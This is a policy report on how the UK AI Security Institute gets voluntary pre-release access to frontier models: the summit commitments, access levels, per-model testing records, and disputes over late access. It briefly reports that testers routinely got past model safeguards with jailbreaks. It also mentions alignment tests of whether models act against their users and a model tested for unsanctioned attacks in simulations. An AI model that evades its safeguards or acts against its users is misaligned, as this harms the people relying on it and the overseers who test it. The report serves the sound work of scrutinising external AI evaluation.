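# What the UK AI Security Institute has achieved with frontier AI developers without legal powers

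## What is the UK AI Security Institute, and what can it ask of developers?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the British government. Its staff test the most capable AI models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, often before release. They check whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and whether people could lose control of it. No British law requires a company to share an unreleased model, so the institute can test one only if the developer agrees.

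*Pre-deployment access* means that an outside tester can use a model before customers can. A *capability evaluation* tests what the model can do, such as whether it can complete a simulated cyberattack. *Safeguards* are measures to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as training it to refuse and filtering out dangerous questions and answers. The institute tests both capabilities and safeguards because a model can be strong in one and weak in the other.

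In *Our First Year*, a post for the institute's first anniversary in November 2024, Oliver Ilott, then its director, and Jade Leung, then its chief technology officer, described how the testing works. Automated benchmarks put hundreds of questions to a model for a quick reading of its abilities. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat work through scenarios with the model in depth. In human uplift studies, which resemble randomised trials, novices or computer science undergraduates attempt a potentially harmful task with AI, and researchers measure whether it makes them any better at it. The institute evaluated 16 models in that first year.

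### From taskforce to institute

The institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 and funded with an initial £100 million. In November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the government made the taskforce permanent and renamed it the AI Safety Institute. The taskforce's researchers became the institute's first staff, and Ian Hogarth stayed on as chair.

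*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for the institute, states its mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute was to evaluate models, carry out safety research and enable voluntary information sharing between companies, governments and the public. The paper gives two reasons for the state to test models. First, companies were running most of the existing tests on their own models, and nobody outside could verify the results. Second, tests that bear on national security need very sensitive knowledge, which only governments hold. The second reason also gives developers some motive to cooperate, because the institute can look for dangers that they lack the knowledge to test for themselves.

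Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that followed Sunak's, renamed the body the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. According to that day's government press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The founding paper had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the things to evaluate, so the work did change somewhat, although Kyle insisted it would not. For frontier developers the change was small, because cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons stayed at the centre of the work.

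The AI Security Institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Its website still describes it as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), but Andy Burnham broke up DSIT soon after he became prime minister in 2026. The government moved responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July 2026, and official announcements about the institute's leadership have since come from there. Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, called the break-up a mistake and pointed out in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that the minister for AI, who used to have a single department behind him, now has responsibilities split between two.

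The leadership changed in the same months. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell are now the directors, and both signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) at the end of November. Ilott moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet to run the AI Taskforce, a new strategy unit, as Civil Service World reported in August in *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Despite its name, the unit has little in common with the 2023 taskforce. Leung stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September and became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

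The institute has over 100 technical staff. Its annual budget is less clear. In 2023 ministers promised to repeat the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. HM Treasury added £120 million in October 2026, but *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives neither the period this money covers nor an annual total.

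### What the companies promised

Press and politicians have often described the Bletchley summit as the moment when AI companies agreed to let the British government test their models before release. Computer Weekly wrote in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* that four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to such testing. In the UK government's closing press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Sunak spoke of a "historic agreement" to test models before and after release.

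The agreed text is much softer. *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement from the UK government, lists ten governments, the European Union and ten company names: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers collaborating to test the next generation of models. They acknowledged that developers have a responsibility to devise and conduct safety tests, that governments have an "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", and that such tests should happen both before and after deployment. The statement does not commit any company to give anyone a model. Axios, in *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023), correctly called the agreement non-binding, but even a binding version would have required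 very little.

Leading companies had made a more direct promise earlier in 2023, when they pledged "priority access" to their systems for the Frontier AI Taskforce, the institute's predecessor. The UK government recorded that pledge in the founding paper and added that it would "seek" the same access for the institute, so the institute was still asking for that access when it launched.

Six months later, on 21 May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced a second, longer set of promises at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, China's Zhipu.ai and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more had joined by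 February 2025.

AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full wording in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework was to set thresholds at which a severe risk from a model would become intolerable, and to explain how the company would stay below them. If no mitigation could keep the risk below a threshold, the company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". That is the strongest clause in either text, but it leaves every judgement to the company, which defines the threshold, measures the risk and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Signatories should take outside evaluations into account "as appropriate", and explain how governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risk, "if at all".

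Neither text settles the practical questions that an outside tester would ask first.

| Question | Bletchley statement, November 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| How early does testing start? | Before and after deployment, with no number of days or weeks | Companies assess risk before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training; no date by which outsiders get access |
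| How deep does access go? | Lists broad kinds of risk; nothing on what testers may use or see | External red-teaming of some kind; nothing on what testers may use or see |
| Which models? | The "next generation" | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones; no list |
| What follows a bad result? | Nothing specified | The company holds the model back if it cannot get the risk below its own threshold |

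How much access testers get matters as much as when they get it. Testers who get the same chat window as a paying customer will learn less than those who also get a version with its safeguards switched off, yet a company could offer either and truthfully say that it had allowed external testing. The wording on sharing information is just as loose. Signatories should give "trusted actors" details they cannot publish, again as appropriate. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) takes up the question this wording leaves unanswered.

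The location of developers' headquarters further weakens Britain's position. In the Seoul text, the trusted actors include a company's "home government", defined as the government of the country where it has its headquarters. For OpenAI and Anthropic, that is the United States. None of the original sixteen companies has its headquarters in Britain, unless one counts Google DeepMind, the London laboratory of a Californian parent, as a separate company. The Bletchley statement similarly makes each government responsible for ensuring that models developed in its own country are tested. It does preserve other governments' right to protect their citizens where a model is in use, and the Seoul text lets a company choose whether to treat the institute as a trusted actor or an independent evaluator. Britain convened both summits, but hardly any frontier developer has specific obligations to it under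 the resulting texts.

### What the institute cannot do

The institute "is not a regulator", ministers wrote in the founding paper, and it is not responsible for release decisions. It cannot compel a developer to provide a model or internal test results, delay a release, or fine anyone. A developer breaks no British law if it declines to share a model, or if it releases one within days of sharing it.

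Three years on, the institute still had no legal power to make companies share their models. In November 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) said that the institute relied on the companies' goodwill for this reason. The next day, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a list of gaps in British AI law in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The gaps included pre-release safety evidence, mandatory incident reporting, powers over model access and a "power to stop". In 2024, Ilott and Leung had written that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, which they called a critical step towards the power and independence it needed. No such law has followed. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, kept the option open in an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain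 in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), saying that the government would legislate "wherever necessary".

Official guidance adds no obligation either. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a 2023 guide to good safety practice in AI companies, opens by warning readers not to read it as policy "that must be enacted".

The institute also has no certificate to withhold. Its evaluations have no pass mark, and Ilott and Leung were firm that it never endorses a model as safe. Developers therefore cannot formally fail, which probably makes them more willing to take part, but a bad result also has no automatic effect.

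Once a model is on sale or its developer has published the trained parameters for anyone to download, the institute can test it without permission, like any other user, and regularly does. It relies on developers' goodwill to test models before release, when a developer can still fix a fault before it reaches the public, and to get deeper access than customers have.

The British government wants other things from the same companies. It announced the institute's new name together with an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The Treasury package that gave the institute £120 million also included a biosecurity laboratory that will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. A dispute over access could therefore jeopardise other benefits to the government, though none of this shows that anyone has softened a test.

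### Five steps from access to effect

For the institute's testing to make a model safer, five things have to happen in order.

1. The institute gets access to the model.
2. It finds something that matters.
3. It tells the developer.
4. The developer changes something.
5. The change would not have happened otherwise.

Evidence for an early step is much easier to find than evidence for a late one, and it doesn't prove that the late one happened. Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, lends the institute a new model three weeks before release. The testers find a jailbreak, which is an input that makes a model ignore its safeguards, and use it to extract instructions for growing a dangerous virus. They send Larkfield a write-up. Larkfield releases the model with a new filter that blocks the attack, and thanks the institute in the system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety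 tests. If Larkfield's own staff had found the same jailbreak a month earlier and had already ordered the filter, the first four steps would still have happened, but the fifth would not, because the public would have been just as safe had the institute never seen the model. Most readers of the card would still conclude that the institute had made the model safer.

Most real system cards will give readers less information than Larkfield's. A line stating that the institute tested a model establishes only the first step. A published finding establishes the second, and a documented fix establishes the fourth. The most useful evidence for the fifth is a developer's admission that it had not known of the problem, or a record of the developer's plans dated before the institute's report arrived, but companies have little reason to publish either.

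The institute cannot release all its results, because they often contain sensitive material, so the lack of a public finding is weak evidence that its testers found nothing. The five steps are also a stricter standard than the one the government set. The institute's official mission is to keep the state from being caught off guard, and a test can serve that purpose at the second step even if the developer changes nothing.

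## Which models were tested before release, and how early?

According to public sources, the institute tested about ten models before release between early 2024 and late 2026. Anthropic has stated how long the testers had for three of them, and the longest period was eight days. The evidence is scattered across system cards, the institute's blog and press reports, and is much better for Anthropic than for OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

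### The first tests

UK AISI had begun testing models before release by 5 February 2024, the date of its third progress report. The Chancellor mentioned one such test in that year's Budget. Ian Hogarth repeated the news in May in the institute's *Fourth progress report*, but named neither the model nor the result.

The model may have been Google's Gemini Ultra. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* reported in January 2025, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the institute had tested Gemini Ultra before its launch. Two of them said the test found no significant risks that were not already known. The dates would fit the Budget announcement, but Hogarth's report does not settle which model it was.

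TIME counted at least three pre-launch tests among the institute's 16 evaluations in its first year. Others covered publicly available models, such as those in an April 2024 exercise, so the institute's totals don't show how many models it tested before release.

### The record, model by model

The lengths of access below come from Anthropic's system cards, as collected in miclchen's Substack post *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The main source for 2026 is UK AISI's blog, where titles and summaries give the model and the subject but often omit whether the test came before or after launch. The December 2026 entry comes from the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which covers a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2.

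In September 2026, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* and Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, described Mythos 5.1 as the first model Anthropic had released without giving the institute prior access. If they are right, the institute must have had access to every earlier Claude model of this period before release. A general claim in a news story is weak evidence about any single model, so the rows for those earlier models have "probably".

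| Model | Developer | Released | Tested before release? | Length of access | Subjects | Where the result appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed model | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unpublished |
| Gemini Ultra | Google DeepMind | Early 2024 | Yes, according to TIME | Unknown | Biology, cyber | Unpublished |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | Yes, a near-final version | Unknown | Unknown | Shared with the US institute |
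| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | Anthropic | 22 October 2024 | Yes | "Limited period" | Biology, cyber, software, safeguards | Joint UK-US report, November 2024 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 5 December 2024 | Yes | "Limited period" | Biology, cyber, software | Joint UK-US report, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | February and May 2025 | Probably | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | March and November 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No post on the institute's blog |
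| ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 | OpenAI | July and August 2025 | Yes | Unknown | Safeguards against biological misuse | Institute's blog, September 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | August 2025 | Probably | Unknown | Alignment | Institute's blog, November 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | September 2025 | Yes, an early snapshot | Under a week | Alignment | System card; institute's blog, November 2025 |
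| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 24 November 2025 | Yes, a snapshot | 8 days | Alignment | System card; institute's blog, November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 5 February 2026 | Yes | 3 working days | Unknown | System card |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April 2026, to selected organisations | Probably | Unknown | Cyber | Institute's blog, April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Cyber | Institute's blog, spring 2026 |
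| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | Probably | Unknown | Cyber | Institute's incident reports |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No post on the institute's blog |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 1 September 2026 | No | None | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | Tested that week; before or after launch unclear | Unknown | Unsanctioned attacks in simulations | Institute's blog, September 2026 |
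| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | November 2026 | Yes | Unknown | Alignment | Institute report, December 2026 |

"Alignment" in the table means tests of whether a model acts against the intentions of the people using it.

The record is least clear for Google DeepMind. Ilott and Leung named it in 2024 among the companies that had worked with the institute to test their most advanced models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) listed Gemini among the models in which the institute had found major safety gaps. Yet no title on the institute's blog up to October 2026 mentions a Gemini model. In the early period, three of the four major developers had not provided the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*.

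### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In late 2024, the institute ran two pre-release tests with its American counterpart, then called the US AI Safety Institute. These give the most detailed picture of what such testing involves.

Nobody has published how many days the testers had. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) mention only "a limited period of access" to the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their report on o1 uses the same phrase.

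The two teams ran separate tests and compared their findings. Staff started with a practice set of tasks and checked the output by hand for faults in the set-up that could make the model seem weaker than it was. They corrected the prompts and the test environment, then ran the full set and wrote up the results. In many tasks the model worked as an agent. Software gave it a goal and a list of tools, ran each command it proposed in an isolated environment, returned the output, and repeated this until the model finished or ran out of steps.

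The institute's cyber tests consisted of 47 challenges in which the model had to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. Fifteen came from a public competition. Specialists wrote the other 32 privately, which made it less likely that the solutions were in the model's training data. Reviewers graded each challenge by the skill it required, from "technical non-expert" (for example, a software engineer with little security knowledge) through "apprentice" (one to three years in the profession) to expert. A model passed a challenge if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, since an attacker can keep trying.

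The main scores are below, with the best comparison model in brackets. They come from the two joint reports and the official summaries by NIST, the US standards agency that housed the American institute. The summaries are *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

| Test | Run by | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
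| 40 public cyber challenges | US | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Cyber, technical non-expert level | UK | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| Cyber, apprentice level | UK | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| Improving a machine-learning model | US | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

Many of these gaps are too small to mean much. Claude's lead at apprentice level, 36% against 29% of 14 tasks, is a difference of one task. In the o1 exercise a month later, the same Claude model scored 46% at that level, on 13 tasks. The o1 report is also inconsistent about o1's own score at that level, which is 46% in one summary line but 36% in the results section and in NIST's account.

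The two teams concluded that o1 was largely on a par with existing models. The exception was cryptography, where it solved three challenges in the American set that no other model had solved.

In biology, the American team used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Claude did worse than human experts in most categories. With software for analysing genetic sequences, it did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein. The British institute also tested biology, the area of risk that worries governments most, but did not publish its findings either time.

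The safeguard results were the least flattering to the developer. The American team got past Claude's safeguards in most cases using publicly known jailbreaks. The institute also used private jailbreaks of its own and found that the safeguards "can be routinely circumvented". NIST noted that this matched earlier research on other companies' systems and that safeguards inside a model are only one of the defences a company can use. The testers did not run an equivalent test on o1, and the version they received lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public release.

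That early version of o1 also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The testers rewrote parts of their agent software, ran everything, fixed more faults and ran everything again within the same limited period. The British team wrote that it did not have time to assess the upper limit of o1's cyber capabilities (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). It had tried only one agent design, only two of its tasks were at expert level, and none matched the skills of a state-backed attacker. Both teams also spent far less on each task than a human specialist would have cost, so a determined attacker with more money might have got more out of either model.

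Both developers received the initial findings before release, but the public reports came out later, four weeks after release for Claude and 13 days after for o1. The launch documents disclosed little more than that tests had taken place. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions the joint testing in one sentence, and OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) refers to the evaluations as "not included in this report".

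### What each kind of access allows

In 2023, according to TIME, British officials asked AI companies for their models' weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, partly because other governments would then ask for the same. Officials dropped the request once they realised they could do the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and privately admitted that asking had been a mistake. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, has not ruled out asking again.

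That left the institute running its tests on the companies' own computers, where company staff might watch. A company that knew the questions could adjust its model to pass. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests and to let individual testers stay anonymous, and the institute agreed never to type classified information into a model. Its testers ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, reasoning that a model able to give detailed laboratory help with the first can do so with the second.

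Even without a model's weights, testers can have very different amounts of access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts access into three levels. The paper comes from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, and had Google's support. It covers evaluation companies and independent researchers, not government regulators, but its technical distinctions also apply to the institute.

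The lowest level of access, called black-box access, lets a tester send queries and read the answers, with only basic documentation. This is enough for trying jailbreaks and for measuring any skill the model will demonstrate when asked. It works badly for measuring dangerous knowledge, because a refusal does not show whether the model could have answered.

A "helpful-only" version of a model has not been trained to refuse requests, so the tester can measure what the model knows and then test the safeguards separately. OpenAI supplied such versions when the institute examined the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in 2025, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. RUSI does not list them separately. The nearest category on its list is the power to modify a model's safety controls, which lets an outsider do far more than a ready-made version does.

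Being able to read a model's reasoning counts as middle-level, or grey-box, access. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, but customers may see only a summary or nothing. A tester who can read the raw steps can see why an attack failed and what nearly worked. For the two OpenAI products, the institute could read the automated safety monitor's reasoning, so its testers could study how the system recognised a harmful request.

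Information about safeguards also saves time. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received models at several stages of development, configurations that customers never see, and data from the classifiers that screen requests. Without such material, testers with only a few days would have to spend some of them working out which defences exist.

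Testing an early checkpoint gives the developer more time to fix what the test finds, but the model may change before launch. A near-final checkpoint is closer to what customers will use, but leaves hardly any time for repairs. The o1 test had both disadvantages, because the model was immature and the testing period was short.

White-box access, the top level, lets testers examine a model's weights, internal activity, training data and design documents. Hurel and colleagues expect it to give the most accurate risk assessments. Nothing in the public record suggests that the institute has had this access to an unreleased model from a leading company, and TIME reported in early 2025 that the institute lacked the staff and infrastructure to examine the weights of frontier models.

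Developers do have security reasons for limiting access. The RUSI paper rates types of access against types of risk, where "high" means that the access would be a primary means of attack. Permission to alter a model's internals is rated high for tampering, bypassing safeguards, real-world misuse and intruders keeping their access after a test ends. Permission to read the internals is rated high for theft. Even plain querying is rated high for jailbreaks and medium for theft, since someone can train an imitation on enough of a model's answers. Hurel and colleagues based these ratings on workshops, published research and reported incidents, and call them indicative.

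To guard against theft, they recommend logging evaluators' sessions and reviewing the logs, but the institute obtained a promise of no logs so that companies could not study its tests. Both positions are reasonable, and a company that wanted to limit access could cite the advice on logging in good faith.

### What the memoranda promise

Britain has also made agreements with individual companies. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, names OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as parties to these agreements, and reports that all four have shared frontier models for evaluation before deployment. This does not show that they have promised to share future models.

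The agreements have different purposes. Anthropic's concerns AI in public services. Google DeepMind's memorandum of December 2025 concerns research, and UK AISI's blog describes it as an expansion of an existing collaboration. The same blog describes the work with OpenAI and Anthropic on model security as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". Microsoft's partnership, from May 2026, comes closest to testing, as it covers evaluating high-risk capabilities, testing safeguards and researching how society can withstand harm from AI.

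None of these descriptions includes a promise to provide models before release, a minimum number of days or a list of models. The US institute seems to have got something more specific. TIME reported that it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to gain access before deployment. The British arrangements can't have guaranteed much, because they did not prevent Anthropic from releasing Mythos 5.1.

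### Short periods, deeper access

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the institute published in October 2024, gives time estimates for three levels of testing. Light testing is automated and takes a few days to run, or one to two weeks including the time staff need to check and write up the results. Standard testing adds manual work, such as new attacks on the safeguards, and takes another week or two. The most thorough testing takes several weeks because it includes full expert red-teaming and sometimes human uplift studies. The institute reserves it for models that show a large jump in ability or worrying results at the earlier stages.

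By that measure, every period that Anthropic has stated was too short for thorough testing. Eight days with Opus 4.5 would have allowed standard testing at best. Three working days with Opus 4.6 would have allowed a run of automated tests, with little time left to check them. The institute received its snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025 and had less than a week to test it, which Anthropic described as "fairly short notice".

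Other testers also had little time. miclchen records one-week windows for the US government's testers on both Opus models, and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. The short windows were therefore probably due to Anthropic's release schedule rather than any particular reluctance towards Britain. Three periods from a single company are also too few to establish that access is getting shorter, though Anthropic does at least publish such figures.

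The institute's access to models has changed more clearly in depth than in length. In 2024 the publicly known tests mostly involved querying a model and running it as an agent. By 2025 the institute was working with helpful-only variants, monitor reasoning and classifier data, at least in its safeguard work with OpenAI and Anthropic. Burges Salmon links that year's more sophisticated findings to this access and to sustained contact between the institute and developers. On its website, the institute makes the broader claim that it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Sustained contact partly makes up for a short final test, because staff who have spent months on a company's safeguards can build on that work when the next model arrives.

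The institute's publications have become narrower over the same period. The two joint reports of 2024 each covered three or four subjects and described their methods at length. Most later posts on particular models cover one subject, usually cyber or alignment. Hurel and colleagues say the institute tested 30 models in its first two years, well above the number with published results. Outsiders can now more easily find out what the institute learned about a model's hacking skills than whether it learned this before the model's release.

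## When did developers give access late or not at all?

By April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit, three of the four leading developers had reportedly not given the institute any model before release. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before the institute had received it. There is little evidence about other cases, mainly because the government will not say which models it has asked for or received.

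### The first months after Bletchley

In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared their models with the institute before release. Only Google DeepMind had, according to a summary of the report in a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Anthropic had already launched Claude 3, which the newsletter called the most powerful publicly available model.

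The following month, UK AISI gave a more positive account, writing that it had "seen real engagement from the leading companies" on testing before release and would share more in due course. The same progress report mentioned only one completed test of that kind. Both accounts can be true, since a single test is consistent with only Google having provided a model, and "engagement" can include talks that have not yet led to access. Politico's account was soon out of date, because Anthropic and OpenAI both supplied models before release later that year.

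Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reports that the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government for a list of the models the institute had tested before release, with the findings and any changes that followed. The committee also asked which models the institute had failed to get access to and why, and for the name of any developer that had refused. Computer Weekly put a similar question to the technology department and got no response.

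The new government formally replied to the committee's report in January 2025. According to SCL's summary for technology lawyers, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), ministers agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult shortly on binding rules for the most powerful models. *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) had already reported that officials wanted to work with more companies and expected legislation to make that easier.

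### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best-documented case of late access, because journalists and campaigners asked Google the same question for five months. The dates below come from TIME, Fortune (2025) and *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause AI development. A model card is Google's equivalent of a system card.

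| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases the model, labelled "experimental", with no safety report |
| 3 April | Google's head of product for Gemini says the model has no card because the release is experimental |
| 9 April | Google does not answer Fortune's questions about British or American government testers |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card that does not mention outside testers |
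| 28 April | Google adds a 17-page document that refers to "third-party external testers" without naming them |
| 29 August | PauseAI publishes an open letter from parliamentarians; TIME reports that the institute got the model only after release |

The 17-page document reported "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, so the institute had good reason to want early access to the model. Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after 25 March, but nobody has published the exact date.

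PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive, accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust". The letter had 60 signatories when it came out and now lists 63, from more than ten parties. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and state for each release which governments and other outsiders had tested the model and when. They also complained that Google would not say whether the institute had taken part in testing. The answer TIME obtained was more damaging, because it showed that the institute had been given no chance to test the model before the public could use it.

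Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments. Its spokesperson said that its models undergo safety checks by the institute and others, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". The statement gave no date for the checks. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quoted it without the timing that TIME had obtained, so readers could easily have concluded that the institute tested the model before release.

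Google seems to have done better with its next flagship model, Gemini 3, by giving the institute access before release. A parliamentarian assumed this in a question in January 2026, and the minister neither confirmed nor disputed it in reply.

### Did Google break its promise?

On access itself, Google probably did not break the Seoul commitments. They required it to assess risks before deploying a model and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google said that it had run its own tests before the March release, and they did not oblige it to involve the institute. Even PauseAI, in its timeline, accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of this clause.

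The case on transparency is stronger. Signatories also agreed to explain how governments take part in assessing risk, "if at all". A company can therefore answer that no government took part, but it can hardly give no answer. Google ignored a direct question in April, then referred to testers without naming them, and confirmed the institute's role only in late August. Its best defence is that the clause sets no deadline, but then a company could never break the clause, because it could always explain later, and the signatories can hardly have meant that. On any ordinary reading, Google was in breach for about five months.

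Much also depends on the meaning of "deployment", which Google interpreted in its own favour. Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, argued that experimental releases let the company collect feedback from limited use, and that the model card would follow at the production launch. If only a production launch counts as deployment, the institute may have received Gemini 2.5 Pro "before deployment" even though it was already public. But the release was not limited. Within days Google had offered the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, and the "experimental" label made no difference to what they could do with it. The open letter's definition of deployment fits the purpose of outside testing much better, because such testing is supposed to find dangers before the public can exploit them.

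Other companies have used labels in a similar way. Nolan noted that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025, on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI published the report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after launch, the same delay as for Google's first card. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London, and that other apparent violations worried it too. The amount of publicity about Google is therefore a poor guide to how it compares with its rivals.

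No court or regulator could rule on any of this. Peter Kyle said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests, but by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans for AI regulation to stay closer to the Trump administration.

### Companies with no visible arrangement

In May 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told the Commons that the institute had engaged with "all the frontier companies" before they deployed their models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026). He was more specific in July, when he named Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI as the companies whose closed models the institute could evaluate before release, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He said the institute had evaluated all of their recent "core frontier models",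 but he did not know whether it had evaluated the first generation.

Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP on the committee, objected that the institute had only interim results for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from a shortened testing period, and had been unable to verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5. Narayan disputed that it had been unable to evaluate the models, said that the companies' safety documents mentioned the institute, and offered the committee more detail. He also said that Britain got its first look "well before deployment", which is hard to reconcile with the access periods Anthropic has stated, none of them longer than eight days.

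Meta was not on Narayan's list, although it was a party to the Bletchley statement and signed the Seoul commitments. The next sign of trouble after Politico's 2024 report was Meta's 2025 model card for Llama 4, which was about as brief as Google's first one for Gemini 2.5 Pro and drew similar criticism. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records Narayan's reply that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models it tests or can access, citing commercial and security sensitivities.

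xAI, Elon Musk's company, made the same promises as Meta. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 and had published no safety report by the end of August. Asked in early 2026 whether the institute had assessed Grok before launch, Narayan said that it regularly tested models "across leading labs" but would not discuss particular ones, according to Parallel Parliament's *Grok* (2026). A follow-up question about what information the department held got much the same reply in March, as Parallel Parliament shows.

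These answers don't establish that Meta or xAI refused access. The institute may never have asked them, or may have received models without disclosing it. But Narayan was defending the voluntary system in July and had good reason to name as many cooperating companies as he could, so he would probably have mentioned xAI if it had been giving regular access before release. His omission of Meta is weaker evidence, because he was talking about closed models and Meta had built its reputation on open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run.

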